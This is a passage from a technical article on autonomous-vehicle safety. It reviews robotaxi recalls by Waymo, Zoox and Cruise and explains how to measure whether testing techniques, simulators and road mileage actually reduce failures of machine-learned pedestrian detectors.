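Another recall that Waymo filed on November 19 concerned a police officer's hand signal. Tiền Phong reports that in May 2026 a Waymo car correctly stopped for an officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when they had gone, the car drove on without a signal to do so and collided with another vehicle. As in Tempe, the software apparently did not keep useful information it had. Engineers could test for this by hiding the officer for a few seconds in a simulation and checking that the car stays stopped. The car may well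 use a learned model to recognize hand signals, but ordinary code can keep a stop command in force until someone cancels it. Waymo completed an update for this problem on November 6.

### Failures in detecting and predicting

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has reported failures that look more like limits of machine learning. On June 20, 2026, one of its empty cars entered a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, and later reversed under remote guidance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox updated all 105 affected cars and said it knew of no similar event.

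If the training data contained little smoke, it had the same kind of gap as a dataset without wheelchair users. A list of driving conditions that included smoke could have exposed the gap before release. A runtime monitor might have detected the smoke on the road, since SMIRK's autoencoder detected heavy fog when it received the whole image. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, a week before the recall, the top US car safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. This suggests that lists of driving conditions should include a separate category for emergency scenes.

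An earlier filing comes closest to describing a learned component. In April 2025 a Zoox car in Las Vegas collided with a passenger car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) says that when another car crept out of a driveway and stopped, Zoox's software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that it would continue. Trained models are often overconfident, though a hand-written predictor could be too. Engineers who test the cases where the software is least certain would probably miss this one, because the software is confident. Two days after the crash, Zoox used simulation and analysis to confirm that the problem arose only above 40 mph (64 km/h). Simulation could therefore expose the failure, at least once engineers knew which situation to simulate.

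A month later, an electric-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stopped Zoox car and fell beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could stop detecting a person lying next to the car.

Zoox could have learned from an earlier crash involving a competitor, Cruise, which was then General Motors' self-driving company. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 cars and attributed the manoeuvre to its collision detection software, which had misclassified the crash as a side impact. That software may or may not have used machine learning, but the decision to pull over after a side impact was a rule. Engineers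 doing a hazard analysis could have considered what happens if a person is under the car when it starts to pull over, then tested that case by placing a dummy there in a simulation.

### What the record leaves out

| Failure | Where the account points | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Unstable classification and written rules | A death |
| Cruise, 2023 | Collision detection and the rule for pulling over | A serious injury |
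| Zoox, car in a driveway, 2025 | Prediction, possibly learned | A collision |
| Zoox, person beside the car, 2025 | Detection at close range | A collision |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | New predictions combined with older features | Waymo's monitoring, and a media report that prompted NHTSA |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | The response to detected water | One event with an empty car |
| Waymo, officer's signal, 2026 | Failure to retain a command | A collision |
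| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | Recognition, priorities or both | Waymo's review of events on the road |
| Zoox, smoke, 2026 | Detection, possibly learned | One event with an empty car |

Every failure in the table came to light on the road, but this does not show that testing before release is useless, because recalls omit faults that engineers found and repaired earlier. Suppose a company's tests catch 990 of 1,000 faults in its rules and 10 of 20 faults in its trained models. Ten of each reach the road. The two kinds would look equally well controlled in the recall record, although the tests caught 99% of the rule faults and only half of the model faults. The mix of causes in the table therefore cannot show which techniques work.

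Reporting is also selective. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after the media reported a single incident, and a similar event without a camera nearby might have gone unnoticed. Cruise later paid a penalty for omitting from its first reports to the regulator that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Robotaxi companies can examine detailed recordings from their own fleets, but a private car may leave no record. Nobody files a report if the example car's detector misses a wheelchair user and the driver brakes in time.

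The Straits Times reports that federal investigators are examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Until they publish their findings, nobody can reliably attribute the collision to a fault in perception or planning, or to the child's sudden appearance.

Hindsight makes the techniques look better than they are. After reading about smoke, a creeping car or a hidden police officer, an engineer can easily name a test that would have exposed the failure. Before release, engineers had to choose that test from thousands of others, and these accounts rarely list the tests that were run. It would be fairer to give engineers the older software without the incident reports and count how many of these failures they find.

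## How to measure whether a technique reduces ML failures

A carmaker can measure a technique's effect with a controlled experiment. One group of testers uses the technique and another does not, and both examine detectors whose faults the organisers already know. The example below uses invented numbers to evaluate a darkening test, a metamorphic test that dims daylight images until they look like dusk and checks that the detector still finds the same people.

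### Designing the experiment

The organisers first write down a failure mode and the hazard it leads to. Here, the failure mode is that the detector returns no box for a walking pedestrian at dusk in any of the 28 images available before the car must brake, and the hazard is that the car does not brake. A vaguer aim, such as "better performance in poor light", would let them choose whichever measure happened to improve.

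The organisers then build 20 faulty detectors, each with a different fault that makes it miss more people at dusk. For example, they train one without any dusk images and another on dusk images in which the annotators left some people unmarked. They also train 20 healthy detectors on data without such flaws, because otherwise testers could get a perfect score by reporting a fault every time. They use a large reserved set of images to confirm that each faulty detector does miss more people at dusk. Someone other than the designers of the darkening test should choose the faults. Since seeded faults only partly resemble real ones, the organisers should also include real faults from any earlier detectors the company kept.

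Both groups of testers examine all 40 detectors using the company's current practice, such as reviews, a labelled test set and simulator runs. One group then spends 100 hours on the darkening test, while the other spends 100 more hours on current practice. Without the second group's extra hours, the darkening test would get credit for faults that any additional work might have found. The organisers assign testers at random so that the best ones do not all end up in the same group.

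The testers do not know which detectors are faulty, or how many. A fault counts as found only if a tester's report describes it well enough for a developer to fix it. The person who judges this should not know which group wrote the report, so the organisers first remove any mention of darkened images.

Developers then repair two copies of each detector, one using each group's reports, and the organisers count how many people each repaired copy misses in new encounters.

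| | Extra current practice | Darkening test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty detectors identified, out of 20 | 11 | 18 |
| Faults that only this group found | 1 | 8 |
| Healthy detectors wrongly reported, out of 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Walking pedestrians missed at dusk after repair, per 10,000 encounters | 60 | 3 |

The effectiveness of the darkening test for this failure is 1 − 3/60 = 95%. This is higher than the share of faults it found (90%) because the two faults it missed were mild. Effectiveness can also be lower than the share of faults found if developers misunderstand a report or if retraining creates a new weakness. The organisers should therefore measure other misses, such as failures to detect children in daylight.

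Finally, they repeat the experiment with new faults, another city and a different camera, because the designers may have tuned the dimming to catch the original faults, perhaps without realising it. If the test finds only 11 of the 20 new faults, that figure is a better guide than the original result to how the test will perform on the company's next detector.

### Reading the results

If a test finds 18 of 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 68% to 99%. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval is about 85% to 94%. The 200 faults must all be different, because retraining one faulty detector ten times mostly shows how well the test detects that one fault.

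The comparison between the groups depends on the faults that only one group found. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the darkening test helps, but a second experiment could easily find a smaller advantage.

The false alarms matter more in practice than they appear to in the table, where half the detectors are faulty. Suppose only 10 of every 100 new detectors at the company have such a fault. At the rates in the table, the darkening test would flag nine of those ten and 18 of the 90 healthy ones, so two thirds of its reports would be false. Developers might start to ignore the reports.

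A high effectiveness for one failure can also hide a low effectiveness for another. The darkening test overlooks people whom the detector misses in any light, so it reduces misses of wheelchair users by only 10%. The effect on the road depends on how often each failure occurs:

| Failure mode | Failures per million km before | Reduction | Failures per million km after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a walking pedestrian at dusk | 8 | 95% | 0.4 |
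| Misses a wheelchair user | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |
| **Both** | 10 | 78% | 2.2 |

Failures involving wheelchair users now make up 82% of the total, up from 20%. A second technique that removed 95% of the remaining misses at dusk would prevent fewer than 0.4 failures per million km, so the company should work on the wheelchair-user failures next.

The lower the failure rate, the more trials it takes to demonstrate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, the number at which (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ falls to 5%. If one trial fails, it takes about 47,400. The 28 images of one encounter count as a single trial, because misses tend to persist from one image to the next. If someone steps out in front of the car once every 10,000 km, 30,000 encounters would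 take 300 million km of driving. Carmakers therefore rely mainly on recorded images and simulators, and need to know how well the results predict performance on the road.

### Image-level accuracy and vehicle-level safety

The easiest measurement is the share of labelled images in which the detector misses a person, but it can rank techniques in the wrong order. Suppose a car meets 1,000 people and takes 28 images of each. The detector misses ten of them in all 28 images, which makes 280 misses, and another 280 misses are scattered among the other 990 people. Technique A removes all the scattered misses. Technique B removes only 30 misses, by detecting the ten people in their first three images, but this is enough for a car that brakes after three detections in a row. The measurement ranks A above B, although with A the detector still misses the same ten people in every image.

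| | Images with a miss | People the car does not brake for |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 560 | 10 |
| Technique A | 280 | 10 |
| Technique B | 530 | 0 |

Technique A is 50% effective and technique B about 5% when measured by images, but A is 0% effective and B 100% when measured by whether the car brakes.

Researchers have measured a similar discrepancy in steering. In offline testing, a network receives a fixed set of images, and testers compare each output with a label. In online testing, the network drives a real or simulated car, so each output affects the next image it receives. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to two networks that steer from camera images, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 simulated scenarios. A network failed offline if its average steering error was 2.5° or more, and online if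 the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The two methods disagreed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and in every disagreement the network passed offline and failed online.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, extended the comparison to 90 scenarios and a third network, Komanda:

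| Network | Scenarios failed online | Of these, also failed offline | Scenarios failed only offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 36 (47%) | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 15 (21%) | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 23 (30%) | 1 |

For every network, offline testing missed more than half of the failures that occurred in online testing. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, but the errors added up until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A search for conditions in which offline testing would be enough, such as curved roads or rain, covered more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. No rule it produced could predict whether offline and online results would agree with an accuracy above 71%.

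The size of the disagreement depends partly on the pass thresholds. The team calculated that an error of 2.5°, the offline limit, would take a car a metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. A faster car would drift that far sooner, so the limit was lenient for the faster scenarios. The team reports that halving it changed the counts but not the conclusion. The networks also failed at least 80% of the scenarios online, and none of them detected pedestrians. The percentages therefore do not apply to emergency braking, but errors that look harmless in single images can add up there too.

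### From the simulator to the road

Both halves of that comparison took place in a simulator. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the same drives with a small physical car on indoor tracks. They tested a modular system, which finds obstacles with lidar and then plans a path, and an end-to-end network that steers from camera images. In two intermediate methods, the real car drove either on entirely simulated sensor data or on real sensor data with simulated objects inserted (called mixed reality). The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

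| System and track | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, same track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator predicted too few failures in some cases and too many in others. To find out why it had missed the modular system's failures, the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures had come from perception. The simulator had missed them because its lidar data was too clean.

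Errors like these would distort the evaluation of a technique. The modular system did not fail in simulation, so a technique that made its perception more reliable would appear useless. A technique that stopped the end-to-end network from leaving the simulated road would appear excellent, although the real car never left the road on the same track.

In this experiment, with only eight runs each, a difference of four failures to none could arise by chance about 8% of the time. The modular system found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without any training, so its result is not specifically about ML. The end-to-end results are clearer because the simulator and the real car gave opposite results in every run on both tracks in the table.

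An earlier study, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), found similarly mixed results with a small electric car. The steering angles predicted by the networks carried over from the virtual to the physical world, but the resulting driving sometimes did not. Adversarial attacks worked much more easily on virtual images than on real ones, and the failures they caused there did not correlate with those in the real world. A technique that defends a simulated car against such attacks may therefore do little to protect a real one.

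Other comparisons of simulated and physical tests are more encouraging. Vassilev and colleagues ran more than 10,000 simulated scenarios and a limited set of tests with a physical vehicle. In the physical tests, perception got worse in the way the simulations had predicted. But a simulator that correctly predicts that fog makes detection worse can still be wrong about how much a technique helps.

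Engineers from several companies say in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that the fidelity a simulator needs depends on its purpose. A simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because light, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce. The darkening experiment depends on these effects, so its organisers should restage some of the encounters on a test track at dusk, with a dummy as the pedestrian. They should include encounters that the detector failed in simulation, to find failures that the simulator caused, and encounters that it passed, to find failures that the simulator missed.

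Even when a perception model gives matching results on real and simulated scenes, a technique that improves the simulated results may not improve the real ones. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compared which parts of a real scene and its synthetic copy determined a perception model's output. Agreement between the outputs and similarity between the images were at best weak and inconsistent indicators of whether the model had relied on the same evidence in both. For example, a detector might find a simulated person by an unnaturally sharp outline and a real one by the shape of the legs. Retraining that made it better at using outlines would then improve only the simulated results.

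Researchers have worked more on closing this gap than on measuring its consequences. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies, 76% of which tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 reported more than one type of measurement, such as sensor accuracy together with safety outcomes. Even those do not establish which differences between a simulator and the road change a test's result.

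### Proof from mileage

Testing on real roads avoids the problems of simulation but takes far too long to measure the rarest harms. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States, which was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

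As with the 30,000 trials, the amount of driving required is about three divided by the target failure rate. This calculation also shows when road testing is practical. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system with a supervising driver, for which one failure per 1,000 hours might be acceptable. A company could demonstrate that rate in about 3,000 hours without a failure.

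Mileage is even less suited to measuring small improvements. In the invented example, the darkening test cuts the combined rate of the two kinds of failure from 10 to 2.2 per million km. If two fleets each drove a million km, the one without the improved detector might have about ten failures and the one with it about two, which is just enough to show a difference. But the test cuts misses of wheelchair users only from 2.0 to 1.8 per million km. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, each fleet would have to drive about 745 million km. An experiment with seeded faults could measure it much sooner.

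### Reducing the mileage with other evidence

Werling and colleagues describe the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They use "approval trap" to mean building a complete car and then trying to prove its safety by mileage alone. Their alternative is to measure the parts separately, describe how they combine, and calculate the whole car's risk by simulation.

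They illustrate the saving with three sensors that trigger braking when at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated miss rates are *p*₁ = 1/1,002, *p*₂ = 2/1,002 and *p*₃ = 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same person is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011,

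or about 1 in 91,000. Testing the complete car without looking inside it would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

Nearly all of this saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If a shared cause, such as heavy rain, blinded two of the sensors in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the failure rate would be about ten times the calculated one, but there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters would not include it. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent failures.

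An assessor can also count evidence from before the test, such as the quality of the development work or the record of similar systems. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a cautious version of this approach called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. Suppose the assessor believes with probability *a* that a runtime monitor's failure rate is no higher than an engineering target *e*. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that its rate is at most *b* is at least

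*a*(1 − *e*)ⁿ ÷ [*a*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

With *a* = 90%, *e* = 1 in 100,000 and *b* = 1 in 10,000, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 8,300 trials instead of 30,000. With *a* = 50%, it takes about 32,700, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the number of trials. An assessor who wants to run fewer trials therefore has to justify the 90%, which could be hard for a development method whose effectiveness nobody has measured.

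Salay and Czarnecki complain that the conventional approach treats rigour as a substitute for measurement, and their complaint applies here too. An assessor who raises *a* because the developers followed every recommended method assumes that those methods work. The seeded-fault experiment could test that assumption.

### Recording what kind of failure occurred

Salako and Muhammad's study is mainly about what happens when the records lack detail. A monitor can fail by intervening when the car was safe (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss), but some logs record only that it failed. The missing detail doesn't affect the calculation when there are no failures, but it can make a very large difference after a single failure.

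Suppose an assessor believes that a good monitor rarely fails and may never miss a danger. If the log shows one miss, the most sceptical reading is that this monitor is not a good one, and no number of later successes can then restore the assessor's confidence. If the log records only "one failure", without separating misses from other failures, a modest amount of further testing appears to be enough. Even when the assessor could rule out extremely low rates for both types of failure, in one of the study's examples the analysis that separated them required about a thousand times as many additional successes as the one that did not.

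Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest result. A carmaker would do better to record the type of each failure when it happens. The record should also include whether the person was in a wheelchair and how dark it was, because a combined total can hide the failure that matters.

The study relies on mathematics and illustrative targets, not fleet data. Its basic calculation assumes that the trials are independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, more driving without failures first raised the assessor's confidence and eventually lowered it. A very long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy, for example because the car happened to drive only in daylight.

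### Safety performance indicators and software updates

Measurement continues after the car goes on sale. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, each of which compares data from the road with a claim in the safety case. Suppose the claim is that the detector misses no more than 1 in 10,000 people who step into the car's path, and the fleet records 200,000 such encounters a month. If the claim is true, the company should expect no more than about 20 misses a month. If it counts 35, the claim is probably false, because a detector that just met the limit would miss 35 or more people in only about 0.15% of months.

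The count of missed people has to come from a source other than the detector, since its output doesn't include them. The company could look for cases where the radar found an object on a collision course or the driver braked hard, and have people check the recordings. Some misses will involve neither, so the count is a minimum. The company also needs separate indicators and miss rates for groups such as wheelchair users.

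These indicators can show that a failure has become more common, but they are less reliable for showing that a technique made it rarer. If misses fall after a company introduces the darkening test, the cause might be a new camera or longer summer evenings. The company could learn more by giving the improved detector to a random half of its cars and comparing the two halves over the same months.

Every software update weakens the evidence from earlier driving, because a retrained detector may behave differently. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates or changes in the car's surroundings. If a fleet drives 20 million km between two updates without a particular failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure occurs less than once per 6.7 million km. That is enough driving to check the two invented failure modes, but showing that the cars match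 the human death rate would take about 22 times as much.

If an update only changes a dashboard icon, the carmaker need not discard all the evidence from the old version. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry some confidence over to a new version when the assessor has reason to think it is no worse. A carmaker can look for such reasons by replaying recorded encounters through both versions. Replay tests a detector offline, so the carmaker should also take the encounters where the two versions give different results and run them in a simulator that lets the car respond.

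### The failures nobody thinks to seed

The organisers can only seed failures they have imagined. If they never think of wheelchair users, none of their 20 faults will involve them, and a technique could get a perfect score without reducing that danger. This is a serious limitation of the design because rare failures are the ones that most need a safety technique.

The organisers can rely less on faults they thought of themselves by choosing some at random. They could use software to sort the training images into groups of similar pictures, remove a group at random and retrain the detector. The missing group might be people carrying umbrellas or people beside parked vans, even if nobody had listed them. But this works only for things that appear in the data at least once. For example, it could not have reproduced the Zoox case if no car had recorded heavy smoke.

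A systematic search can also uncover failures that random testing would rarely reach. Li and colleagues calculated the positions and speeds at which a car has just enough room to cross another vehicle's path or merge ahead of it. They argue that a car that can handle these cases will also handle easier ones. Their tests exposed accidents in which the software overestimated what the car could do. However, their simulator gives the driving software a description of its surroundings, so this search does not show which people a detector would miss.

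Two teams working separately can estimate how many failures both have overlooked. Suppose one team finds 12 kinds of failure, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the failures on the first team's list. If it also found half of all failures, there are 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if some failures are hard for everyone to find. That is likely, given that Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes while working separately.

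Road testing can miss failures too. A failure that occurs once per 100 million km has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 million km. A seeded-fault experiment can show whether a technique catches known failures, and a technique that misses those is unlikely to do better with unknown ones. For failures outside the experiment, the carmaker still needs independent sensors, runtime monitors and indicators measured on the road.
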